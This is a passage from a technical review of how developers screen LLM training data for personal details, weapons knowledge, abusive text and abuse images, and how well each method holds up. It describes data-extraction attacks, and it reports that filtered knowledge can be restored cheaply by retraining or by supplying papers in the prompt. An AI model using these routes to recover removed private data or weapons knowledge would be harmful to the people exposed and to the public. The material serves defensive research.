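The zero leakage results overstate how well masking works, because the same taggers masked the data and measured the leakage. If they missed an unusual name in the training text, they would probably miss it in the model's output too. Lukas and colleagues cite a test in which a tagger without specially labelled training data found only 77% of personal details, and they conclude that masking can't fully prevent leakage.

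Masking also raised perplexity from 9 to 16. Much of this increase may just reflect the missing names, since the unprotected model's perplexity rose to 14 when the researchers masked the personal details in its output.

### Rewriting compared with masking

Zhao and colleagues measured leakage from the 100 invented medical records described earlier, in which OpenAI's Privacy Filter left each patient's made-up medicine unmasked. They mixed between one and 64 copies of each record with 5,000 ordinary records, then fine-tuned two models on the mixture.

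One study compared masking with two kinds of rewriting. In plain rewriting, a language model paraphrased each record and kept every medical fact. In privacy-aware rewriting, it also substituted plausible fictional details for any that were rare enough to identify the patient. The comparison included Goldfish, a training method that leaves out about a quarter of the tokens when calculating how well the model predicts a text.

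To measure leakage, the researchers gave each trained model a patient's original record up to the name of the made-up medicine. They then ranked that name against 6,300 similar invented names by the probability the model assigned to each. The table shows how often the name from the record ranked first.

| Protection | Qwen3.5-4B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 73% |
| Masking | 87% | 68% |
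| Goldfish | 53% | 37% |
| Plain rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 24% | 6% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 5% | 1% |
| Differential privacy | 0% | 0% |

Masking made almost no difference when a record was repeated 64 times. The Qwen model wrote the medicine's name 99% of the time after reading 64 unmasked copies, and 94% of the time after 64 masked copies. After a single copy, it did so 16% of the time without masking and 7% with it. The other model needed more repetition. Without protection, it produced the medicine's name about once in 37,000 attempts after reading one copy, and 69% of the time after reading 64.

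This test was deliberately hard for masking because the secrets were outside the filter's categories. Its result is compatible with the earlier one, in which the attackers looked for the same kinds of detail that the taggers had removed.

The result for plain rewriting may be too favourable. The rewritten records usually still named the medicine, but the attack used the original wording, which the model had not seen in training. An attacker who phrased the request differently might succeed more often. The researchers also asked direct questions about the patients. Across all the trained models, the results broadly agreed with those of the attack, but they agreed much less among the models that leaked most.

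Privacy-aware rewriting protected most patients very well but failed for a few. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the typical patient's medicine was no more likely to appear than if the model had never read the records. But in the group whose records appeared 16 times, the Qwen model had a 0.5% chance of writing one patient's medicine, while the chance for the next most exposed medicine was about one in 100 billion. An average over all patients can therefore hide a serious leak for one of them.

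This rewriting had little effect on how well the models predicted unseen medical records, while differential privacy had a much larger effect. However, the researchers used only one random seed, and a model that predicts well on average may still have learned false connections between drugs and diseases like the one mentioned earlier.

A developer can partly check rewritten records before training on them. When a separate language model rated the rewrites for privacy, its ratings closely matched the leakage researchers later measured, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But the rewrites it rated higher for quality tended to produce worse models.

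Replacing only repeated details needs much less computation. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (Joshi and Smith, 2025) tested this on 10,000 Enron emails, in which one address appeared 879 times. It kept the first occurrence of each address and replaced the others with invented ones. This reduced the number of addresses that could be extracted by about 81% and raised perplexity by 5.7%. Deleting the email headers that contained repeated addresses reduced the number by only 69% and raised perplexity by 24%. But the attack used random web text as prompts and extracted only about 0.3% of the addresses even from the unprotected model, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well either method would resist a targeted attack. Every real address also still appeared once in the data after replacement.

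### Removing some data can expose other data

Removing one person's data can make another person's easier to extract. *The Privacy Onion Effect (2022)* measured how well an attacker could tell whether an image classifier had trained on a particular image, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the researchers removed the 5,000 most vulnerable images and retrained, the average score for the ten most affected remaining images rose from 0.42 to 0.80.

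Those ten were the extreme cases, and most images changed far less. The effect was also local, as only a few of the removed images had been protecting each newly exposed one. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, the model compensates for the missing information by memorising other records more strongly.

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in a language model. They inserted Enron email addresses exactly once each into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on the resulting text.

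1. Give the model 25,000 short prompts and collect the training addresses it writes.
2. Delete those addresses from the data.
3. Fine-tune the original model again on what remains.
4. Repeat with the same prompts.

Each deletion stopped the known leaks, but new addresses appeared in the next model's output. It took four rounds of deletion before the prompts produced no more addresses. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance differences between training runs as the cause, the researchers trained five more models on the unchanged data. The models trained after deletions revealed more distinct addresses in all five comparisons.

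The newly exposed addresses were almost as predictable to the first model as the ones it revealed, so they had already been close to leaking. Shared names could partly explain the new leaks. If the data contain two people called Priya, a model that always writes its most likely answer will give only the address it has learned better. Once a developer deletes that address, the model may give the other Priya's instead.

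Adding addresses to the training data can also expose those already in it. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on increasing shares of the addresses. The model trained on all of them revealed 283, while the one trained on half revealed 57. Addresses that were in the data from the start became easier to extract in 41 of 45 comparisons, by up to about 7.5 times.

These results are hard to reconcile completely. The experiment that added addresses sampled randomly from the likely words, while the one that deleted them always took the most likely word, so the two measured somewhat different risks. Together, the results suggest that screening out most addresses makes the remaining ones safer, but deleting a few at a time, for example when people complain, can expose someone else's. A developer who deletes leaked data should therefore test the retrained model for new leaks as well as old ones.

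### Later training changes what leaks

A model can begin to leak an address it has trained on only after further training on other text. Borkar and colleagues found that up to a third of memorised addresses became extractable in this way. The later text usually shared fragments with the address, such as a first name. The team found 177 such cases. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated that stage of training, all but ten of the addresses could not be extracted.

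Fine-tuning can also reduce leakage, depending on the type of data. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on synthetic financial documents and two sets of private German hospital records. The personal data appeared only in the documents the models read, not in the answers they learned to give. The researchers then gave a 1-billion-parameter model the text just before each personal detail in the financial documents and counted how many details it completed correctly.

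| Type of data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 3,402 | 3,601 |
| Email addresses | 2,176 | 2,695 |
| Addresses | 577 | 990 |
| Company names | 3,092 | 2,892 |

In the hospital's discharge summaries, fine-tuning made the model reveal more names but fewer postcodes. In its pathology reports, fine-tuning reduced total leakage. Szep and colleagues suggest that the original model often guessed plausible details, and that fine-tuning on a small set of reports made it write in a narrow clinical style instead.

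These counts include many chance matches. In one test before fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter model produced 1,940 names that matched a name in the discharge summaries, even though it had not been trained on them. Many names are common, so a match doesn't prove that a model memorised anything.

Preference training can suppress names effectively. When Szep and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer masked text to the original, the number of matching names fell from 5,469 to 18. But such training may hide memorised data without removing it.

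In August 2026, Zhang and Mireshghallah showed in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* that training a model on harmless facts can make it leak private data that had been hidden. They trained three finished assistants, ranging from 8 to 671 billion parameters, on 1,052 factual questions, such as a little-known person's birthday, and rewarded correct answers. The questions contained no email addresses.

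Before and after this training, they asked each model for the Enron addresses of 200 real employees, allowing ten attempts per question. They had excluded addresses that follow an obvious pattern, such as first name and surname separated by a full stop. They also asked about 100 fictional employees whose invented addresses appeared nowhere in the Enron emails, so a model could produce one only by guessing. In a separate prompt, they asked each model to list any Enron addresses it could.

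| Model | Employees' addresses recovered, before | After | Real addresses listed freely, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 of 200 | 27 of 200 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 31 of 200 | 74 of 200 | 50 | 83 |

The tracked decoy score stayed at zero throughout training. Of the addresses DeepSeek-V3.1 listed, 82% were real both before and after training, so it became no more prone to inventing them. Its refusal rate didn't change either, so fewer refusals can't explain the increase. The training seems to have made the models better at retrieving facts they had already learned, including private ones.

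Zhang and Mireshghallah report leakage at the point in training when it was highest, which makes the effect look somewhat larger. Their rules also wouldn't exclude an address that a model could guess from a nickname, such as bill.jones for William Jones. Guessing is less of a concern for the free lists because the prompt gave no names. The Enron emails are also a famous public dataset, so models may have memorised them unusually well.

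Developers should repeat leakage tests after each stage of training. If they removed an address before pretraining, later stages can't bring it back unless the new data contain it.

### Leakage or a good guess?

If a model is asked for Anna Kowalska's email address and answers anna.kowalska@gmail.com, it may have memorised the address or guessed it from the name. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that many studies mistake such guesses for leakage. They tested models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages, using personal data from the models' public training corpus.

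Their control measures how much of the answer is already in the prompt:

overlap = length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer / length of the answer

A page might give the fax number 07700 900123 just before the phone number 07700 900124. The two numbers share the first ten of their 11 digits, so the overlap is 10/11, or 0.91. A model could complete the phone number by copying the fax number and changing the last digit.

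Given the preceding 100 tokens, the largest model correctly completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. Among addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero in every language. The model correctly completed phone numbers only when the prompt contained most of the digits.

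Luo and colleagues also tried prompts that contained no clues, such as a request to list some personal email addresses. The largest model produced 140 real addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, a true-positive rate of about 0.3% for each. Some of the output was generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@".

The control may discard some memorisation, because a model can memorise an address that is also easy to guess. But the models performed very similarly on training data and unseen data at each level of overlap, which strongly suggests that guessing explains most of the correct answers.

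The study is good evidence that older pretrained models reveal little ordinary personal data from the web, but it left out fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often reproduced a made-up medicine from a patient's record, which nobody could have guessed. A model can also harm someone by correctly guessing a fact about them, and screening can't prevent this because the model doesn't need to have read the fact.

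### Differential privacy

Developers can also change how a model learns from the data. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the result. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, differ by a single record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

P(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in O) + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. At ε = 0.1, adding a record can raise the probability of any result by about 11%, ignoring δ. At ε = 8, the main setting in several of these experiments, it can multiply the probability by up to 2,981. If a model that wasn't trained on somebody's phone number would write it 0.01% of the time, the guarantee would allow a model that was trained on it to write it up to about 30% of the time.

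The usual method changes each training step.

1. Calculate separately how each example would change the model's weights.
2. Shrink any change above a fixed size.
3. Add random noise to the total before updating the weights.

In practice, differential privacy has protected data much better than its formal guarantee requires. At ε = 8, Zhao and colleagues measured a probability of less than one in 100 billion that a model would write a patient's medicine, even after it had trained on 64 copies of that information. The guarantee is nearly meaningless for that many copies, because ε grows in proportion to the number of records that contain the secret. The models resisted these attacks, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that they would resist others.

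Lukas and colleagues explain that differential privacy protects the person who contributed a record better than the person it describes. If ten coworkers mention Jane's cancer in their emails, the method can hide that any one of them wrote about it, but the model still learns that Jane has cancer.

Differential privacy reduces a model's usefulness by varying amounts. In a fine-tuning comparison by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, it greatly reduced memorisation only at settings where the model's prediction error was several times that of the unprotected model. Szep and colleagues found a much smaller loss on discharge summaries, where the average task score fell from 0.719 to 0.701, but training was unstable. Larger models may also be harder to protect. In the test where preference training left 18 matching names, differential privacy left 1,177.

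### A penalty for memorising

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues introduced TRAP in September 2026 to prevent memorisation without limiting what else a model learns. As described earlier, it compares the model with a reference model trained on the other half of the data.

TRAP adds a penalty to the usual training loss when the model finds a token easier to predict than the reference does:

loss = −log p_model(token) + w × max(0, log p_model(token) − log p_reference(token) − τ)

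τ is the advantage allowed before the penalty starts, and w is the penalty's strength. At w = 1, the penalty exactly cancels the normal push to learn any token whose advantage exceeds τ. At higher values of w, training pushes the model to assign that token a lower probability. Developers don't have to label the sensitive words, because the comparison identifies them.

If every token in a secret of L tokens stays within the threshold τ, the model assigns the whole secret at most e^(Lτ) times the probability that the reference model does. The researchers usually set τ to zero, so a secret that stayed within the threshold would be no more likely than under a model that had never read it. Training doesn't guarantee that every token will stay within the threshold.

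The team tested TRAP on student essays, clinical cases and invented job applications, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. TRAP gave a better balance between memorisation and usefulness than differential privacy and more than a dozen other methods. In one test, 1% of the training examples contained random four-digit numbers, 20 in all, that a model could learn only by memorising them. An unprotected model memorised them almost perfectly. TRAP reduced memorisation to nearly the level of an untrained model, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

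Some of these tests used only a few sensitive items, and none included attackers who adapt to the method. TRAP also needs a second model as a reference, and the protected model learns from only half the data. If a secret appears in both halves, the reference model would learn it too, so the penalty might never apply. The team avoided this by keeping each record's sensitive information in one half.

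### What each method covers

| Risk | Screening | Differential privacy | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare detail that no detector recognises | Usually missed | Covered | Reduced in tests |
| A recognisable detail in many records | Covered if the detector finds every copy | Guarantee weakens with each copy | May fail if both halves contain it |
| An attacker who wants to know whether a text was in the training data | Partly covered | Covered | Reduced in tests |
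| Later training that makes memorised data easier to extract | Covered for removed details | Covered, if later training doesn't reuse the data | Untested |
| Theft of the training files | Covered for removed details | Not covered | Not covered |

The third row matters when a person's presence in the data is itself sensitive, as with the records of a cancer clinic. Lukas and colleagues measured how well they could distinguish training sentences from others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.96 on the unprotected model, 0.82 after masking, and about 0.5 with both masking and differential privacy.

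The guarantee of differential privacy also holds after later training like that in the study of harmless facts. It covers anything someone does with the finished model, provided they don't use the private records again.

Combining masking with differential privacy covers more risks but can make a model less useful. Lukas and colleagues therefore suggest that developers who use both mask fewer details and concentrate on those that differential privacy protects poorly, such as an address that appears in many records.

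## Removing dangerous, abusive and illegal content

Differential privacy and TRAP can keep a model from memorising one person's record, but they don't stop it from learning a subject that thousands of documents cover. To keep a model from learning about weapons, developers use classifiers to find and remove text about them from the corpus.

### How developers build a filter

A classifier learns from labelled examples, which are scarce for weapons knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used harmless stand-ins, starting with 24,453 scientific papers that experts had marked as close to dangerous biology and 66,360 papers on biology in general. A classifier trained only on papers might miss the same facts in a lecture or a news story, so the team had one language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had another label about 75,000 web pages.

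Their filter has a cheap first stage and a more careful second one.

1. Make a blocklist. A language model picked out technical terms from the risky papers, and the team kept 6,178 terms that were clearly more typical of those papers than of general biology.
2. Search every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining corpus, go straight into the training data.
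3. Run the small language model ModernBERT on the remaining documents. It estimates the probability that each one is risky.
4. Remove the documents that score above a threshold.

In tests, the blocklist caught 98% of the risky documents, but only 44–58% of the documents it flagged were risky. That share would be much lower on ordinary web pages, because risky documents are rarer there than in the test set, where they made up more than a third. The second stage is meant to keep harmless documents that the blocklist flagged. Because the team preferred losing harmless text to keeping dangerous text, they set its threshold at 0.0105, so a document was removed if any part of it was estimated to have slightly more than a 1% chance of being risky.

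The team estimated that building and running both stages took less than 1% of the calculations needed to train one of their models. But the filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for a day and a half, about 18% of the chip time for one training run, so counting calculations can understate the chip time that screening requires.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues, whose experiment at Anthropic came up at the start, compared six ways of scoring documents for weapons knowledge. The cheapest counted the names of dangerous items. Another trained a specialist model on harmful text and compared it with an ordinary one:

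score = log p_specialist(document) − log p_ordinary(document)

A high score means that the specialist finds the document much more predictable, so the document probably resembles the harmful text.

The researchers had no labelled documents, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best detector on this artificial test, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model, either alone or with Sonnet as a second stage.

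Adding Sonnet made the filter ineffective, as models trained on the doubly filtered text did slightly better on the weapons test than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A good score on an artificial test is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work, and developers may have to train models on the filtered text to check whether it does.

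With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the weapons test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The questions had four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would still get 25% right. The relative reduction in the part above chance is

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points, and within those margins the reduction ranges from 25% to 41%. Filtering caused no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, science, code or prose. The researchers could choose a stricter or looser threshold, and performance on science fell most when the filter was too aggressive.

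The effect is real but modest. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and the filtered model kept two thirds of that advantage.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with larger gaps in their knowledge. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, with more scientific papers and worked examples in the final phase of 50 billion. For all the filtered models in the table, the team screened the pretraining text with the blocklist alone. The models differed in how the team screened the text for the final phase.

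| | No filter | Both stages in the final phase | Blocklist alone throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Final-phase documents removed | 0% | 4.96% | 9.36% |
| Accuracy on all biology questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| Accuracy on questions that are hard to guess | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |

The last row matters most because the answers to many of the original questions could be guessed from the options. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 46%. The team removed any question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, filtering roughly halved the models' margin above chance. In a harder format, where the model did not see the options together, the filtered models scored close to chance.

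The blocklist alone lowered the average score on general tests by less than one percentage point, and adding the second stage in the final phase avoided any notable loss. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the non-profit that trained the models, concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That may be true of average test scores, but they would not show whether a model had lost its knowledge of a small specialist subject.

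The resistance to retraining mentioned earlier was measured on one of these filtered models. As the researchers trained it on 305 million tokens of the missing biology, its knowledge improved but remained below the unfiltered model's. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which some users might do innocently, did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a dangerous subject.

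How much protection filtering gives depends on what an attacker lacks. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that undoing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues also think computing is no great obstacle, since anyone able to run 100 training steps can probably run thousands, but they think suitable data would be harder to get. Their expert-labelled papers and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. However, the labelled papers are now available to researchers, and nobody has measured how well an attacker could do with a cheaper collection.

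Filtering also fails when somebody supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions about summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summary but nearly matched the unfiltered model when given it. An assistant that can search the web could find such text itself. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupted the model's use of the summary, but no defence survived retraining combined with a supplied summary.

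A company that keeps its model's weights private could benefit from this weakness. It could train one filtered model for all users and give only approved virologists access to a library of specialist papers.

### Filtering single tokens

A page about a hydroponic farm might mention salmonella once. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole page, but a token filter can remove just the mention. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested token filtering by trying to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology.

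Labelling individual tokens by hand would be slow, so they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that often have a recognisable meaning.

1. Find the features that correspond to medical ideas. They kept 600.
2. Mark a token as medical if at least two of these features are unusually active on it.
3. Extend the mark to neighbouring tokens on which at least one feature is active, so that it covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
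4. Train a small classifier on the marked text and run it over the corpus.

The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token to determine whether to mark it, because a word like "virus" means different things in medicine and computing. Developers can then keep the marked tokens as input without training the model to predict them, or replace them with a placeholder. Replacing them removed more medical knowledge than keeping them as input.

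Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the damage from filtering by how much less computing an unfiltered model needed to perform equally well. With tokens replaced, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The figure for token replacement seems to be an extrapolation, because the largest unfiltered model used less than 1,000 times as much computing as the smallest. But token filtering's advantage over document filtering doesn't depend on that figure, because in 521-million-parameter models filtered at various thresholds, it consistently harmed performance on biology less for the same loss of performance on medicine.

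When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in classifier errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, which removes more of both the unwanted and the wanted subject, and then training a larger model that can learn the wanted subject from what remains. This worked in the tests but made the models somewhat worse at everything.

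### Do larger models need stricter filters?

Rathi and Radford also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow, as did two other teams. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters on subjects including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They suggest that a small model learns mostly general patterns of language, which it can get from any text, while a large model has room to learn the subject itself and so loses more when that subject is missing from its training data. Their results for the two largest sizes come from single training runs.

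Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of some models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

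Closing these gaps can still take little computing. Restoring the largest protein model's performance with the removed sequences cost an estimated $47–79 in computing. In *DETER*'s experiments on medicine, a filtered billion-parameter model caught up with an unfiltered one after very little retraining.

| Method used in pretraining | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
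| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering and active suppression | 2.09 million |

The first figure is roughly the length of a novel. Active suppression means that after every 50 ordinary training steps, the developer takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting removed documents. This raised the amount of text needed to catch up twentyfold, to 2 million tokens, which is still very little text.

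O'Brien and colleagues' model resisted further training on 305 million tokens, which seems to contradict this. The most likely explanation is that the tests measured different things. *DETER* counted a model as recovered when it could predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered model, and the style and vocabulary of articles are easier to learn than the facts needed to answer exam questions.

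Imperfect labels are a bigger problem for a real corpus than for these experiments. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data and treated the rest as harmless, the filtered models learned the unwanted subjects almost as well as models trained on all the data with 85% of the computing power. Their alternative method gives each sensitive subject its own removable part of the network, and unlabelled text on that subject tends to train the same part. Deleting that part reduced the figure from 85% to 60%. The method also lets a developer serve different users from one training run, but nobody has shown that it works in a frontier model.

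The largest of these models with a published size has 6.9 billion parameters, so the trend might not continue in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats as an open question whether models that learn more from each example will need more extensive filtering.

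### Abusive text

Abusive content is harder to define by topic than virology. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts pages into five categories of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. Within each category, it separates toxic pages, which promote the harm, from topical ones, which discuss it. A word list can't make this distinction, because a forum that encourages suicide and a charity that helps prevent it use many of the same words. Mendu and colleagues found harmful pages in Common Crawl, and in C4 and FineWeb, which had already been cleaned.

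Developers' filters often cover only some types of dangerous, abusive and illegal content. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes removing sexual content from the corpus and leaves methods for detecting specific harms to future work.

Some researchers doubt that removing abusive text is the best approach. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combines filtering with other treatments, such as rewriting harmful pages to explain what is wrong with them, adding examples of refusals, and tagging harmful passages so that developers can later steer the model away from them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on some toxic text forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity. This training made their models more toxic at first but also easier to correct by adjusting that representation.

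O'Brien and colleagues report that both teams found that, after safety training, models pretrained on filtered text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful output than models pretrained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested the *Safety Pretraining* models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently better at resisting retraining.

O'Brien and colleagues reconcile this with their own success by distinguishing knowledge from tendencies. A model can't work out a precise laboratory fact it has never read, but it can insult somebody using words it learned from polite text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Breadth matters within science too, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites work in which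 filtering out a niche topic gave no durable protection.

Rathi and Radford's refusal test fits this distinction. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with medical tokens replaced refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more of the others. That model may only have had to detect an unfamiliar subject, whereas insults contain familiar words. But the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones, so removing a subject from the training data doesn't always make refusals easier to teach.

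The case for keeping some toxic text therefore depends on what the developer does after pretraining. Keeping it may help a developer who will train and steer the model carefully, but one who releases the pretrained model as it is would pass on the extra toxicity uncorrected.

### Known images of child sexual abuse

Developers have to keep child sexual abuse material out of their datasets altogether. The law also prevents most of them from collecting examples to train a classifier, so they instead compare files with lists of hashes that child-protection organisations have made from known images.

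An exact hash misses an image that somebody has resized, but a perceptual hash can still match it. Matching software counts the bits that differ between two perceptual hashes and reports a match if the number is below a threshold. A higher threshold finds more altered copies but also flags more innocent images. Both kinds of hash can find only copies of images that are already on a list.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the image dataset LAION-5B contained links to suspected abuse images, of which it had identified 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. These were fewer than one in two million of the dataset's links, so inspecting random samples would almost certainly have missed them.

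Companies now report much larger numbers, but they are hard to interpret. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States, gives its 2025 figures in *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Of 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI, 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI services. More than 12,000 reports from other sources concerned abuse material found in AI training data.

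Amazon's reports of child sexual abuse material also concerned training data. The company found the material in data it had gathered to improve its models and removed it before training, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Techdirt points out that none of it was AI-generated, although the reports' category might suggest otherwise. According to NewsX, Amazon told reporters that it matches files against hashes of known material, that nearly all the reports concerned data from outside sources such as public web pages, and that it tends to over-report.

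The 1.1 million reports therefore can't be read as 1.1 million confirmed images. They also did little to help children, because NCMEC says they contained no information investigators could act on. Amazon had not told child-safety officials where the files came from. A developer that stores each file's web address and crawl date, as recommended earlier for tracing poisoned data, could include them in its reports.

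### What filters remove by mistake

O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter removed documents such as an article about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia entry on a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. The first two mention a disease in passing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their false-positive rate is probably high.

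Filters for abusive language can remove mentions of some groups of people more often than others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) took five samples of about 100,000 English pages from Common Crawl and identified the people named in them who have entries in Wikidata, a public database. They grouped these people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. They then ran common filters over the sentences that named these people. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

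| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Classifier used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective, a commercial-scale classifier from Google | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

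In nearly every comparison, the filters removed more text related to women than to men from the same group. The classifiers used for Dolma and the Pile removed text related to Western women about three to four times as often as text related to Western men. Whether a group was post-colonial made less difference, and under C4's word list, post-colonial status was associated with fewer removals.

Some of these removals were probably intended. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. Other removals look like errors, since "married to" was one of the phrases that most often triggered the HateBase list.

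The effect on the corpus as a whole is small. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and would account for about 21.2% after the C4 word list, the harshest of the five filters. But the study counts only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it doesn't measure how filtering affects ordinary people's writing about their own lives, where a word list may do more damage.

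Filters also differ in what they flag as abusive. The Pile's classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's flagged. A developer who runs both would catch more abuse but would also get the false positives of both.

Quality classifiers cannot replace filters that detect harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier built one that favours text resembling Wikipedia, and it kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. A second, trained to favour pages that Reddit users had recommended, kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the harmful ones. Both slightly raised the share of harmful sentences in the remaining text.

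## What rules require and what developers disclose

Chinese standards limit how much unlawful content training data may contain. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data but largely leaves the choice of filters to them. US security agencies have issued advice on training data. None of these texts sets a minimum share of poisoned documents that screening must catch.

### China's 5% limit

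Two national standards on generative AI from China's State Administration for Market Regulation took effect on 1 November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654, 2025) covers whole services such as public chatbots. *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652, 2025) covers training data in more detail.

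The "T" marks both as recommended standards, which are not binding. The binding rules are the government's Interim Measures of 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft of GB/T 45654 as a supporting document that makes those rules more specific. Officials can still use the final version when they register and test services that could influence public opinion, so companies that offer such services have a strong reason to follow it. In a note to their English translation, editors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

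The standards describe the following procedure.

1. Before collecting data from a source, check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", do not collect from that source.
2. After collection, check another sample from each source. If more than 5% of it is unlawful, do not train on data from that source.
3. Filter all the remaining data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
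4. Test the result. People check at least 4,000 random items and must find at least 96% of them acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data and must find at least 98% acceptable.

In GB/T 45654, a source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset, and the checks in step 4 apply separately to text, images, audio and video. The unlawful content falls into 29 categories. Some are also screening targets elsewhere, such as pornography and privacy violations. Others are political, including incitement to subvert state power and harm to the "national image". The suggested assessment method calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

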